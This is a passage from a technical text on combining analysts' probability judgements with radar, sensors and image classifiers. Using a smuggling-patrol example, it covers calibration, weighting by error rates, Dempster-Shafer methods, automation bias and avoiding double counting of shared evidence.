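A simpler method is to divide each probability by the sum, which gives 0.58 and 0.42. This is safer for a fusion system when there are several hypotheses. Suppose the analyst gives 0.9 to drugs, 0.5 to weapons and 0.05 to people. The nearest coherent set is 0.7, 0.3 and 0. No later evidence can raise the 0, because Bayes' theorem updates a probability by multiplying it. Dividing by the sum gives 0.62, 0.34 and 0.03, so the third probability can still rise.

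In the 2018 tribe experiment, the nearest-set adjustment cut the analysts' average error from 0.23 to 0.15 (35%). Dividing each estimate by the sum of the estimates instead cut the error to 0.13. But when Mandel and colleagues applied the nearest-set adjustment to random numbers, the error fell by a similar proportion, from 0.33 to 0.21. Most of the gain came from reducing the numbers to a sensible size, and the corrected answers still contained little information about which tribe was most likely. Writing 25% for every tribe would have given an error of about 0.135.

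### Averaging across people

Averaging several analysts' probabilities cancels some of their individual errors but does not remove a bias they all share. After adjusting the 50 analysts' answers, Mandel and colleagues averaged them and reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below the original 0.23. Most of the improvement came from averaging the first three analysts. Giving more weight to the more coherent analysts did not help, although it had in earlier studies.

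Averaging random answers reduced error by about as much as averaging the analysts' answers, because averaging pulls random answers towards 25%. But only averaging the analysts' answers steadily improved the ranking of the tribes as the group grew. The analysts therefore had some real information that individual errors had hidden.

The 61% is still less impressive than it sounds. Anyone who ignored all 12 attributes and used the tribes' shares of the population as probabilities would have had an error of about 0.10, almost as low as the corrected average of 50 analysts. That method would, however, have ranked the wrong tribe as most likely. A designer should compare any corrected judgement with the base rate before concluding that the correction worked.

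### Recalibration and extremising

Recalibration corrects probabilities that are consistently too cautious or too bold. A common formula is:

corrected probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

The formula raises the odds to the power a. Values of a above 1 push probabilities away from 0.5, which statisticians call extremising, and values below 1 pull them towards it. With a = 2, an analyst's 0.7 becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84. If an analyst with even prior odds moves only half as far as Bayes' theorem requires on the log-odds scale (a c of 0.5), a = 2 exactly undoes the conservatism. Mandel and colleagues note that making the Canadian strategic forecasts more extreme could remove much of their underconfidence.

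The formula uses 0.5 as its neutral point. On a route where one vessel in five is smuggling, an analyst with no evidence should answer 0.2, but the formula with a = 2 changes this to 0.06. If the analyst's fault is underrating evidence, the designer should first divide out the starting odds and then apply the power to the implied likelihood ratio.

Coherence adjustment should come before recalibration. Recalibrating the incoherent 0.7 and 0.5 separately gives 0.84 and 0.5, which are even further from summing to 1. Adjusting them to 0.6 and 0.4 first and then recalibrating gives 0.69 and 0.31.

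An average may need extremising even if every analyst is well calibrated. Suppose three analysts start from 0.5, and each sees a different, independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Each reports 0.8, so their average is also 0.8. Someone with all three pieces would have odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, or a probability of 0.98. The formula gives the same result with a = 3. If all three analysts had seen the same radar trace, 0.8 would already be right, and extremising would make the combined estimate overconfident. The right value of a depends on how much evidence the analysts share, so the system needs a record of what each of them saw.

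### When correction does harm

With few outcomes, a designer can easily correct an error that isn't there. Suppose an analyst is perfectly calibrated and the patrol searches ten vessels, each of which the analyst gave a 0.7 probability of smuggling. There is about a 15% chance that nine or ten are smuggling. A designer who fitted the formula to nine out of ten would choose a = 2.6 and turn every future 0.7 into 0.9. There is also about a 15% chance that five or fewer are smuggling, which would suggest lowering 0.7 to 0.5 or less. The designer should start with a = 1, move it only gradually as outcomes come in, and keep the change only if it improves the Brier score on reports not used in the fitting.

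A correction can also be right for one task and wrong for another. People in the poker-chip experiments underreacted to strong evidence and overreacted to weak evidence, so undoing the error requires setting a to about 3.1 (1/0.32) for the strongest chips and 0.7 (1/1.42) for the weakest. Using the strong-chip value on reports about weak chips would move them more than four times as far as they should go. The patrol faces the same risk if it fits a correction on clear daytime cases and applies it at night. Correcting in the wrong direction also makes reports less accurate. Extremising with a = 2 would have turned a 90% estimate from the overconfident American officials in Friedman's survey into 99%.

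People may also change their answers once they know about the correction. Suppose an analyst who believes 0.84 has always written 0.7, and the system has learned to turn this into 0.84. If the analyst hears about the correction and starts writing 0.84, the system will produce 0.96. Another analyst might write 0.6 so that the screen shows 0.7. The tribe experiment could not reveal such behaviour, because the analysts had finished answering before the researchers applied any statistics. But Edwards suspected something similar in his war simulation when participants could see the system's probabilities.

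Keeping the correction secret would be a poor solution because analysts could not check how the system used their reports and would probably find out anyway. The system should store the original number beside the corrected one, with the date and the value of a. If an analyst receives calibration training or learns about the correction, the designer should treat later reports as a new series and reset a to 1 until there are enough outcomes to re-estimate it. Otherwise the patrol may train an analyst out of underconfidence and then still correct for it.

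## Setting the weight of a person's report

After correcting an analyst's numbers, the designer must still decide how far each report should move the fused probability. If the designer knows the analyst's error rates, Bayes' theorem gives the answer. Most other methods are substitutes for error rates that nobody has measured.

### When the error rates are known

The confusion matrix for the patrol's observer has four entries.

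| True state | Says "yes" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Honest | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Dividing the top entry in each column by the bottom one gives likelihood ratios of 4 and 0.25. If the observer's errors are independent of the radar's, both among smugglers and among honest vessels, these ratios fully determine how much weight the observer's report gets.

This observer is unusual in being equally accurate with smugglers and honest vessels. Suppose a more cautious lookout says "yes" to 60% of smugglers and only 2% of honest vessels. On an even mix of vessels, the lookout is right 79% of the time, almost the same as the observer's 80%. The lookout's "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 30, and the "no" has one of 0.41. After the radar cue, a "yes" therefore raises the probability of smuggling from 0.5 to 0.97, while a "no" lowers it only to 0.29. A single reliability score would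 hide this difference, so the system should store the rate of "yes" reports for smugglers and the rate for honest vessels separately.

A person's rates can also change from night to night. *On Integrating Human Decisions with Physical Sensors for Binary Decision Making* (2018) presents a mathematical model in which devices have a fixed threshold for reporting "yes" and people's thresholds vary at random. Suppose the observer has rates of 0.7 and 0.05 on strict nights and 0.9 and 0.35 on lax ones. If the two kinds of night are equally common, the averages are still 0.8 and 0.2. A "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 14 on a strict night and 2.6 on a lax one. If the system has no information about which kind of night it is, the right ratio for a single report is 4.

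### When the record is short

Suppose the observer's rates come from only ten smugglers and ten honest vessels, with eight hits and two false alarms. Someone with a true hit rate of 0.6 could easily have produced the same record. To allow for this, the designer can start with a uniform prior, which treats every hit rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, and then update it with the record. The expected rate is:

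expected rate = (number of "yes" answers + 1) / (number of cases + 2)

This gives a hit rate of 9/12 = 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 3/12 = 0.25. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" falls from 4 to 3, and the vessel's probability after the radar cue falls from 0.80 to 0.75. The expected rates are the right ones because the chance that this observer says "yes" to a smuggler is the average over the hit rates the observer might have.

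| Record for smugglers and honest vessels | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" | Patrol's probability |
|---|---|---|
| No cases | 1 | 0.50 |
| 8 of 10 and 2 of 10 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 80 of 100 and 20 of 100 | 3.9 | 0.79 |
| 800 of 1,000 and 200 of 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.80 |

An observer with no record therefore has no influence, and the weight of their reports grows as outcomes are recorded. The method also prevents unwarranted certainty from small samples. If the observer had raised no false alarms in ten cases, the raw rates would give an infinite likelihood ratio, and one "yes" would raise the probability to 1. The expected rates give a ratio of 9 and a probability of 0.90.

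The uniform prior can be criticized for treating an observer who misses every smuggler as just as plausible as one who catches them all. If earlier observers had hit rates of about 0.8 and false-alarm rates of about 0.2, the designer could give a new observer a prior equivalent to ten cases at those rates. The same record of eight hits and two false alarms would then give a likelihood ratio of 4. The choice of prior matters most when the record is shortest, so an auditor should be able to see which prior the designer chose.

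Uncertainty about an observer's rates also affects the weight of repeated reports. Suppose the observer with the ten-case record looks at the vessel twice and says "yes" both times. Multiplying the two reports' ratios of 3 gives 9, but the correct combined ratio is 7.5, even if chance errors on the two looks are independent. Both answers depend on the same unknown rates, so if the observer is worse than the record suggests, both are weaker evidence than they appear.

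### Pooling stated probabilities

Error rates suit "yes" and "no" answers. When an analyst states a probability, a designer may be tempted to average it with the system's own. Let A be the analyst's probability, S the system's and w the analyst's weight, between 0 and 1. There are two common formulas:

- Linear pool: fused probability = w × A + (1 − w) × S
- Logarithmic pool: fused odds = (odds of A)ʷ × (odds of S)¹⁻ʷ

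Suppose the analyst reports a probability of 0.8, the system gives 0.2, and they have equal weight. The linear and logarithmic pools both give 0.5. If a new radar cue with a likelihood ratio of 4 then arrives, the probability rises to 0.8. If the cue instead arrives before pooling and is used in both estimates, the analyst's probability rises to 0.94 and the system's to 0.5. The linear pool then gives 0.72, while the logarithmic pool still gives 0.8. This is a good reason to prefer the logarithmic pool, because a fusion system can't control the order in which reports arrive. However, a single source can force the logarithmic pool's result to 0 by reporting 0, however strongly the others disagree. The designer can prevent this by limiting inputs to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99.

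Neither pool can produce a probability outside the range of its inputs. This limit is sensible when the sources have seen the same evidence, but it makes the result too cautious when they have seen different evidence, as with the three analysts in the previous section, whose separate findings justified a probability of 0.98. The value of w also has to come from outside the formulas.

Valsecchi (2018), in *Learning from Experts*, reviews an approach that doesn't use w. The designer treats the analyst's number as data, like an instrument reading, and asks how often the analyst gives that number in each true state. If the analyst writes 0.7 for 30% of smugglers and 10% of honest vessels, a 0.7 has a likelihood ratio of 3. An analyst whose numbers are unrelated to the truth gets a ratio of 1 and has no influence. This is the same method as the confusion matrix, with stated probabilities in place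 of "yes" and "no", so the designer needs a long record to estimate the likelihoods and has to guess them without one.

Genest and Schervish worked out in 1985 what a designer can do with less information. Their formula, as Valsecchi gives it, is:

new probability = prior + λ × (analyst's probability − the probability the designer expected the analyst to give)

Here λ (lambda) is a weight. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and the analyst, who tends to give high numbers, was expected to say 0.6. If the analyst does say 0.6, the probability stays at 0.5 because the report was expected. A linear pool with equal weights would raise it to 0.55. The two methods agree when the expected answer equals the prior and w equals λ. A designer who uses a linear pool therefore assumes that the analyst's answers are right on average.

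### An exponent on the likelihood ratio

A designer who distrusts a report can raise its likelihood ratio to a power w below 1. Phillips and Edwards used the same formula, with c in place of w, to describe conservatism, but here the designer chooses the power. The adjustment for a ten-case record, which reduced the ratio from 4 to 3, is equivalent to setting w to 0.79.

The exponent suits a source that consistently overstates the evidence or repeats information the system already has. It is a poor model of a source that is sometimes worthless. Suppose an expert has a hit rate of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 when she sees the vessel clearly, but half the time she sees nothing and guesses "yes" or "no" at random. Her overall rates are 0.745 and 0.255, so the likelihood ratio is 2.9 and the patrol's probability after a "yes" is 0.75. An exponent of 0.5 would turn her best ratio of 99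 into 9.9 and give a probability of 0.91. A designer who used the exponent here would, like Johnson's image interpreters, trust an unreliable source most when its report sounded most conclusive.

### Dempster-Shafer discounting

Dempster-Shafer theory represents ignorance separately from doubt. It spreads a total "mass" of 1 over sets of hypotheses, and any mass a source puts on "smuggling or honest" represents its lack of information about which is true. If a designer puts 0.8 of an observer's mass on smuggling and 0.2 on "smuggling or honest", the probability of smuggling is at least 0.8 (the belief) and at most 1 (the plausibility).

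Shafer's discounting rule reduces the influence of an unreliable source. With α as the source's reliability:

- New mass on a specific hypothesis = α × old mass
- New mass on "smuggling or honest" = α × old mass + (1 − α)

At α = 0.75, the mass on smuggling falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the uncommitted mass rises to 0.4, so the range widens to between 0.6 and 1. The range shows the patrol how little it knows, which a single probability cannot do. But a designer who sets the masses by hand can leave out the observer's false-alarm rate, and could then assign the same 0.8 to a report from someone who said "yes" to every vessel.

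*Threat assessment of a possible Vehicle-Born Improvised Explosive Device using DSmT* (Dezert and Smarandache, 2010) applies a variant of the theory to a test problem in which someone must decide whether to evacuate a building. A man under surveillance drives a customised white Toyota. Ten minutes ago, a camera recorded a white Toyota 200 metres from the building. An analyst with ten years' experience concludes from the video that the man is probably near the building now. A number-plate reader gives a 30% probability that the car is his. Five minutes ago, a camera 15 kilometres away recorded a similar car, and an analyst new to the job concludes that the man is probably not near the building.

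Dezert and Smarandache turned the experienced analyst's "probably" into a mass of 0.75 on the man being near the building, and the novice's "improbable" into a mass of 0.25 on the same hypothesis. They left the rest of each analyst's mass uncommitted, so the novice's doubt became weak evidence that the man was near the building. Combining the two opinions gave a belief of 0.81, higher than the 0.75 from the experienced analyst alone. If the designer had instead treated the opinions as probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 from analysts with even priors, their likelihood ratios of 3 and 1/3 would have cancelled out.

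In one version of the calculation, Dezert and Smarandache set the reliability of the background information at 0.9, the experienced analyst and the plate reader at 0.75 each, and the novice at 0.25. These values hardly changed the result. When all sources were treated as fully reliable, the belief in danger was 0.35 or 0.39, depending on the rule for handling conflict between sources. With the chosen reliabilities, it was 0.36 under both rules. The recommendation in every case was to evacuate.

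The inputs made the recommendation hard to change. Under the broadest definition of danger, which covers the man, his car or both being near the building, no source put any mass specifically on safety. Belief in safety was therefore 0, so any positive belief in danger was enough to favour evacuation.

The reliability of the background information mattered much more. When Dezert and Smarandache defined danger only as the car being near the building, cutting their trust in the statement that the man drives a white Toyota from 1 to 0.1 lowered the probability of danger from 0.83 to 0.32 and reversed the recommendation to evacuate. If the man certainly drives that car, evidence that he is near the building is also evidence that the car is. Without that link, the calculation favoured the man being there without his car, because the plate reader's result was uncertain. Under the broadest definition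 of danger, the recommendation was still to evacuate.

An auditor should therefore vary each hand-set reliability in turn, including those of facts that nobody thinks of as reports, and ask what each number is based on. Here the analysts' reliabilities were based on their time in the job, although Dezert and Smarandache acknowledged that a new analyst might be brilliant. Among the Canadian forecasters described earlier, senior analysts were only slightly better than junior ones.

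Another question in the problem was whether the experienced analyst was worth more than the plate reader and the novice together. Dezert and Smarandache instead compared both analysts with the plate reader. They preferred the analysts because those two gave a generally narrower range of probabilities, but a narrow range can be wrong. The plate reader could not have narrowed the range much, because it gave no information about where the man was.

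### Informants' tips and drug smuggling

Supporters of Dempster-Shafer methods can argue that these methods require fewer assumptions than Bayes' theorem. Zlatsin (2013) tested this on a problem very like the patrol's in *Combining Multiple Types of Intelligence to Generate Probability Maps of Moving Targets*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. In that problem, a task force intercepts drug shipments from South America. The task force's sensors give a precise place and time but can miss a vessel or raise a false alarm. Informants can make the same errors, and are often vague or wrong about where and when the vessel will sail.

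In the basic model, one vessel travels along a known route at a known, constant speed, so its departure time determines its position at any later moment. A tip about the departure and a radar detection far along the route are therefore both evidence about when the vessel left, and the system can combine them.

Zlatsin compared Bayesian updating with several versions of Dempster-Shafer theory in a simulation. The Bayesian method assumed that the distribution of the informant's messages was known and uniform, but it gave the best results even when the informant violated these assumptions. All the methods did poorly when the informant's messages were non-uniform and his reliability was low, or the system wrongly took it to be low.

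An example shows why non-uniform messages cause trouble. Suppose an informant correctly names the night a vessel will sail 40% of the time. If his errors are spread evenly over the other six nights, he wrongly says "Friday" 10% of the time when it sails on another night. A tip for Friday then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.1 = 4. But if half his wrong tips are for Friday, because that is when his friends talk, the ratio is only 0.4/0.3, or about 1.3. His reliability is 40% in both cases, so the designer also needs to know which wrong answers he gives.

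Zlatsin's result is a useful argument against choosing Dempster-Shafer theory just because the assumptions behind Bayes' theorem look doubtful. But he simulated the informants, and real ones may violate the assumptions in ways he did not test. He also developed a method for estimating the informant's reliability and the vessel's location together, which is related to the problem of learning error rates during operation.

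### Whether confidence should change the weight

An observer who says "yes, I'm certain" seems to deserve more weight than one who says "yes, I think so". Whether this is true depends on the observer's record. Suppose the patrol divides its observer's answers by stated confidence and finds these rates:

| Answer | Share of smugglers | Share of honest vessels | Likelihood ratio | Patrol's probability |
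|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, certain | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.92 |
| Yes, unsure | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.3 | 0.57 |
| No, unsure | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| No, certain | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The overall rates are still 0.8 and 0.2, but confidence makes a large difference. Another observer with the same overall rates might say "certain" for three-quarters of both correct and incorrect "yes" answers. A "yes" would then have a likelihood ratio of 4 with or without "certain", so the system should ignore this observer's confidence.

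The system should therefore treat "yes, certain" as a separate answer with its own measured rates. It should not use the observer's "90% sure" directly as a multiplier, because that would give more weight to people who always sound certain. But four kinds of answer need more scored cases than two. With only 20 cases, it is better to record the confidence but leave it out of the calculation.

Bucci (2015), in *Assessing the Performance of Data Fusion Algorithms Using Human Response Models*, used a model from cognitive psychology to study how fusion rules handle people's choices and confidence. He wanted to repeat tests with the same people while changing one setting at a time. This is impractical with real participants, so he simulated people using parameters that psychologists had estimated from individuals in earlier experiments.

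In the model, a person choosing between two answers gathers noisy evidence, which moves a running total up and down until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. Evidence continues to build up for a short time after the choice, and the final total determines the stated confidence. In the model's simplest form, the total at the moment of choice is the same every time a person chooses the same answer, so differences in confidence come from the evidence gathered afterwards. If real observers work this way, asking for their confidence a few seconds after the answer should be more informative than asking at once. A patrol could test this prediction with little effort.

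Bucci simulated people judging which of two lines was longer (32.00 or 32.27 millimetres, for example), which of two American cities had the larger population, and which way a field of dots was moving. Some of the simulated people concentrated on accuracy and others on speed. He combined their answers using rules from detection theory, Bayesian probability and Dempster-Shafer theory. In some tests the rules used only the stated confidence, and in others he also discounted each person's report. For the moving dots, he combined the answers of five simulated people with those of a computer classifier and averaged the results over 10,000 trials.

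This is a good way to find weaknesses in a fusion rule before paying for a trial with people, but it can't supply the weight for a particular observer at sea. The parameters came from short laboratory tasks, and Bucci acknowledged that the models might need more validation with human decision makers. He left fatigue, stress and anxiety, which can all occur on a night watch, to future work.

People may also change their stated confidence if it affects their influence. Valsecchi describes work by Bayarri and DeGroot (1989) on systems that increase an expert's weight when the expert gave a high probability to what turned out to be true. Suppose a system multiplies each analyst's weight by the probability they gave to the true outcome, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. A junior analyst with very little weight believes the chance of smuggling is 0.7, while everyone else says 0.5. Reporting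 0.7 would increase the junior analyst's expected weight by about 16%, but exaggerating to 1 would increase it by about 40%. An analyst who already has nearly all the weight has the opposite incentive and will avoid extreme reports. The patrol can reduce the problem by judging analysts' performance with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, rather than by the weight the system gives them.

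### Combining a classifier with a person's label

Modern image classifiers give a probability for each possible category, while a busy observer may give only a label. In 2021, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers proposed a method for combining the two. The designer first trains the classifier, then uses a separate set of cases with known answers to build the person's confusion matrix. For each category, the system multiplies the classifier's probability by the rate at which the person gives the observed label to that category. It then divides the products by their sum:

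fused probability of category y = (classifier's probability of y × rate of this label for y) / sum of these products over all categories

Suppose the patrol's observer looks at a vessel and says "smuggler".

| Category | Classifier's probability | How often the observer calls it a smuggler | Product | Fused probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Fishing crew | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
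| Private yacht | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The method applies Bayes' theorem with the classifier's output as the prior. The observer doesn't have to state a probability or label the classifier's training images. The method assumes that, within each category, the observer's label is independent of the classifier's output.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to calibration when a system combines a person and a classifier in this way. It starts from the idea that a source can be calibrated for a broad group of cases but not for smaller groups within it. Anna, who gave every vessel 20%, was calibrated for all vessels together but might not have been for fishing boats and yachts separately.

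They proved that, if the independence assumption holds, the combined probabilities remain calibrated for the groups that the classifier distinguishes. In general, this isn't true for the groups that the person distinguishes. Suppose half of the observer's "yes" answers are for vessels where crates moved from one boat to another, and 95% of those vessels are smuggling. The other half are for vessels on an odd course, and 65% of those are smuggling. If the system receives only "yes", it gives every vessel an 80% probability of smuggling, which is right on average but too low for the first group and too high for the second.

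A better way of combining a single label with the classifier's output would not solve this. Nalisnick and colleagues tested the best possible combination in a simulation, and its calibration error was 0 across the classifier's groups. Across the person's groups, the error was 0.09 when the person and the classifier had overlapping information and 0.14 when they had separate information. The proofs assume that the person's underlying judgement is well calibrated. This generous assumption strengthens the negative result, because even an ideal observer loses information when the report is a single label.

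The observer is still worth including despite the loss, because the combined probability can be better than the classifier's alone. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest collecting several predictions from people or training the classifier to take account of the distinctions people make. A simpler option for the patrol is to record "yes, crates" and "yes, odd course" as different answers and measure the error rates for each.

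Another possibility is to let either the classifier or the person decide each case, but this requires more of the system, which must predict where the person will be more accurate. Suppose the classifier is right 70% of the time. The observer is right 95% of the time when the deck is visible and 55% when it isn't, and the two conditions are equally common. If the system had data on whether the observer could see the deck, it would choose the more accurate of the two in each condition and be right 82.5% of the time. Without that data, it would always choose the observer and be right 75% of the time. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that combining is the more natural choice when people have a lot of information that the system lacks.

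Combining a person's report with a classifier's output can give the wrong probability when both use the same information. Suppose a classifier correctly calculates that 70% of vessels with a certain appearance are smuggling, and the observer sees only the same picture. If the observer says "yes", multiplying the odds by 4 raises the probability to 0.90, although the report adds no information and the correct probability is still 0.70. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that even a perfect classifier becomes miscalibrated in this way when the system combines it with an informative person who uses the same information.

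Their experiments agree with the proof. They first combined an image classifier, whose calibration they varied, with 28,997 labels that 145 people had given to photographs. The best-calibrated classifier never produced the best combination, probably because an error in the classifier's confidence can offset the double counting. They then used images of skin lesions with simulated people. The best-calibrated classifier produced the best combination when the simulated person saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, but the worst-calibrated version gave the most accurate combination when the simulated person used the same image model as the classifier. For the patrol, the confusion-matrix method is therefore safest when the observer is on deck with binoculars, and least safe when the observer is watching the classifier's own video feed.

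## Avoiding double counting when people share information with each other or with the machine

Double counting can happen between two observers as well as between an observer and a classifier that use the same video feed.

### Conditional independence and how it fails

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the reports are conditionally independent. This means that once we know whether the vessel is smuggling, one person's answer tells us nothing more about the other's. For two answers A and B:

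P(A and B | smuggling) = P(A | smuggling) × P(B | smuggling)

The same must hold for honest vessels. Two independent observers can still agree often, because both respond to the truth, so we can detect shared errors only by looking at smugglers and honest vessels separately. If two independent observers each have a false-alarm rate of 0.2, both should raise a false alarm on 4% of honest vessels (0.2 × 0.2). A much higher figure means that their errors are correlated.

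This can happen when two people have the same source. Suppose an informant with the observer's error rates tells two officers that a vessel is smuggling, and each officer passes on what he said correctly 90% of the time. One officer's "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 2.8. Multiplying the two officers' ratios gives 8.1, but the correct ratio for both reports together is 3.8. No number of officers could raise it above 4, because that is the likelihood ratio of the informant's own report.

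Reports are also not independent when one person repeats a judgement or sees the machine's answer before giving their own. An observer who says "yes" at 22:00 and again at 22:10 may just be remembering the first answer, so a designer needs a model of how one observer's successive reports depend on each other.

### Two "yes" reports

After the radar cue, the patrol puts the odds of smuggling at 1 to 1. Two observers, each with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, then say "yes". If they are independent, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94.

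Now suppose the second observer copies the first half the time and makes a separate judgement the other half.

- If the vessel is smuggling, the first says "yes" with probability 0.8, and the second then agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Both say "yes" with probability 0.72.
- If the vessel is honest, the first says "yes" with probability 0.2, and the second then agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Both say "yes" with probability 0.12.

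The joint likelihood ratio is 0.72/0.12 = 6, and the patrol's probability is 0.86. If the second observer always copies, the joint ratio is 4 and the probability stays at 0.80, its value after the first report.

The second observer's own hit and false-alarm rates are 0.8 and 0.2 in all three cases, so an auditor who checked each person separately would find nothing wrong.

Copying makes agreement less informative but does not weaken the evidence from disagreement. If the first observer says "yes" and the second says "no", the second cannot have copied the first, so the "no" keeps its full likelihood ratio of 0.25 and the probability returns to 0.5.

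### How the machine's answer gets into a person's report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or to act on a wrong recommendation. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. An analyst who starts from the machine's estimate may adjust it too little, even with good reasons to disagree.

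Psychologists measure the effect of advice on a numerical estimate with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose an analyst has no evidence about a vessel and would report a probability of 0.5. The screen shows the software's probability of 0.80, and the analyst moves halfway, to 0.65. If the software treats 0.65 as independent evidence from an analyst who started at 0.5, it calculates a likelihood ratio of 1.9 and raises its own probability from 0.80 to 0.88. When the screen shows 0.88, the analyst again moves halfway, to 0.77. The software replaces the old report with the new one and raises its probability to 0.93, although there is no new evidence about the vessel.

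Double counting can happen even when the analyst is unbiased. An analyst is right to move towards a good machine's answer, but a report that gives that answer exactly the right weight is still partly based on it. Training people to trust the machine appropriately will improve their decisions, but it won't make their reports independent of the machine.

### How far people move after seeing advice

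The experiment closest to the patrol's problem asked people to identify aircraft from pictures. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right in half of the conditions with advice and wrong in the other half, so it was no more accurate than a coin toss, but participants did not know this.

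The main results come from easier rounds in which people could check the answer against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), and the public did so 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%). These estimates adjust for practice scores, age and attitudes to AI. Military training may explain the difference, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar.

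Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high. It seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice, because the number of trials it is based on is close to the total number in which participants received AI advice on the easier rounds.

Numerical estimates moved much more in an experiment with medical images. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with an AI system's prediction on the screen. On average, the experts' final estimates reflected a weight of 0.55 on their own earlier estimate and 0.44 on the AI's prediction. With a ten-second countdown, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48.

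The machine's predictions reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the results were worse on the practical question of whether a sample had more or less than 25% tumour cells. In 38 of 560 cases, an expert who had been right alone answered wrongly after seeing a wrong prediction, while a correct prediction fixed an expert's mistake in only 29. No group repeated the task without the machine, so some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency between attempts.

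For a fusion system, the weight of 0.44 matters more than the errors. If software treated the experts' second estimates and the machine's predictions as separate evidence, it would count the predictions again at nearly half weight.

People who give a machine's advice too little weight can still lose their independence from it. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 315 online workers who answered multiple-choice questions, saw a chatbot's answer and then gave a final one. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, even though they gave the chatbot only about a quarter of the weight that Bayes' theorem implies. The chatbots, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b, are now old, but the result shows that advice can change many answers even when people heavily discount it.

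Findings from online workers may not apply well to professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for this bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work, perhaps because they had a reason to check the advice. There is also little direct evidence on intelligence analysts. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, randomly gave some of 30 participants an AI tool for an analysis task and compared them with the rest. That design can show whether the tool helps, but not how much an individual's judgement changes after seeing its output.

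### When overlap makes advice harmful

Correlation neglect is treating sources that share evidence as if they were independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically when this error makes a person less accurate with a machine's advice than without it.

Their model concerns an estimate of a quantity, such as the hour at which a vessel left port. The evidence consists of many independent cues of equal quality. The person sees some of them, the machine sees some, and each source's signal is the average of its cues. The overlap coefficient is the share of the machine's cues that the person already has:

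λ = number of shared cues / number of cues the machine has

The person knows how accurate each source is and how uncertain the starting estimate was. The person's only mistake is to treat the machine's answer as independent.

Suppose the starting estimate is as informative as one cue, the analyst has four cues and the machine has two. If a single cue has an expected squared error of 1, the analyst working alone has an expected squared error of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.200.

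| Machine's cues that the analyst already has | Error if the analyst allows for overlap | Error if the analyst neglects it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| One of two | 0.179 | 0.184 |
| Both | 0.200 | 0.224 |

In the last row, the machine adds no new information. An analyst who ignores the overlap gives the machine's two cues twice the weight of the others, so any errors in those cues have twice the effect.

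On average, the machine's advice never harms a fully rational user, because the best use of it is at least as good as ignoring it. To use it that well, the user must calculate correctly and also know how the machine's errors are related to their own, and few people have that information.

For someone who neglects overlap, advice is harmful when two conditions hold together. More than half of the machine's cues must already be known to the person (λ above 0.5), and the machine must be weak:

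machine's cues < (2λ − 1) × (starting estimate's cues + person's cues)

With λ = 0.75 and the same analyst, the limit is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 cues. A machine with four cues, three of them shared, is above that limit but still reduces the error from 0.200 to 0.185. The double counting is worse than in the table's middle row, but the new cue and the averaging of more evidence outweigh it.

Kong and colleagues extended the model to yes-or-no decisions and added trust, a multiplier on the weight a person gives the machine. If the person neglects overlap completely, advice can be harmful only when λ is above 1 − trust/2. This limit is again 0.5 with full trust, and rises to 0.86 at the online workers' estimated trust of 0.285. The workers' estimated overlap was 0.07 with GPT-4o and 0.13 with Llama, far below this limit. Kong and colleagues could also reject complete neglect, but they could not determine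 from the data how much overlap the workers allowed for.

Distrusting the machine therefore protects against double counting, but it also wastes the machine's new information. The low overlaps also offer the patrol little reassurance, because an observer and a classifier looking at the same deck probably share far more evidence than an online worker and a chatbot answering physics questions.

Software can neglect correlation just as a person can. A program that multiplies likelihood ratios without checking for shared evidence does so every time. Its advantage is that a designer can measure the overlap and correct the program once for all later cases.

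### Recording the person's judgement first

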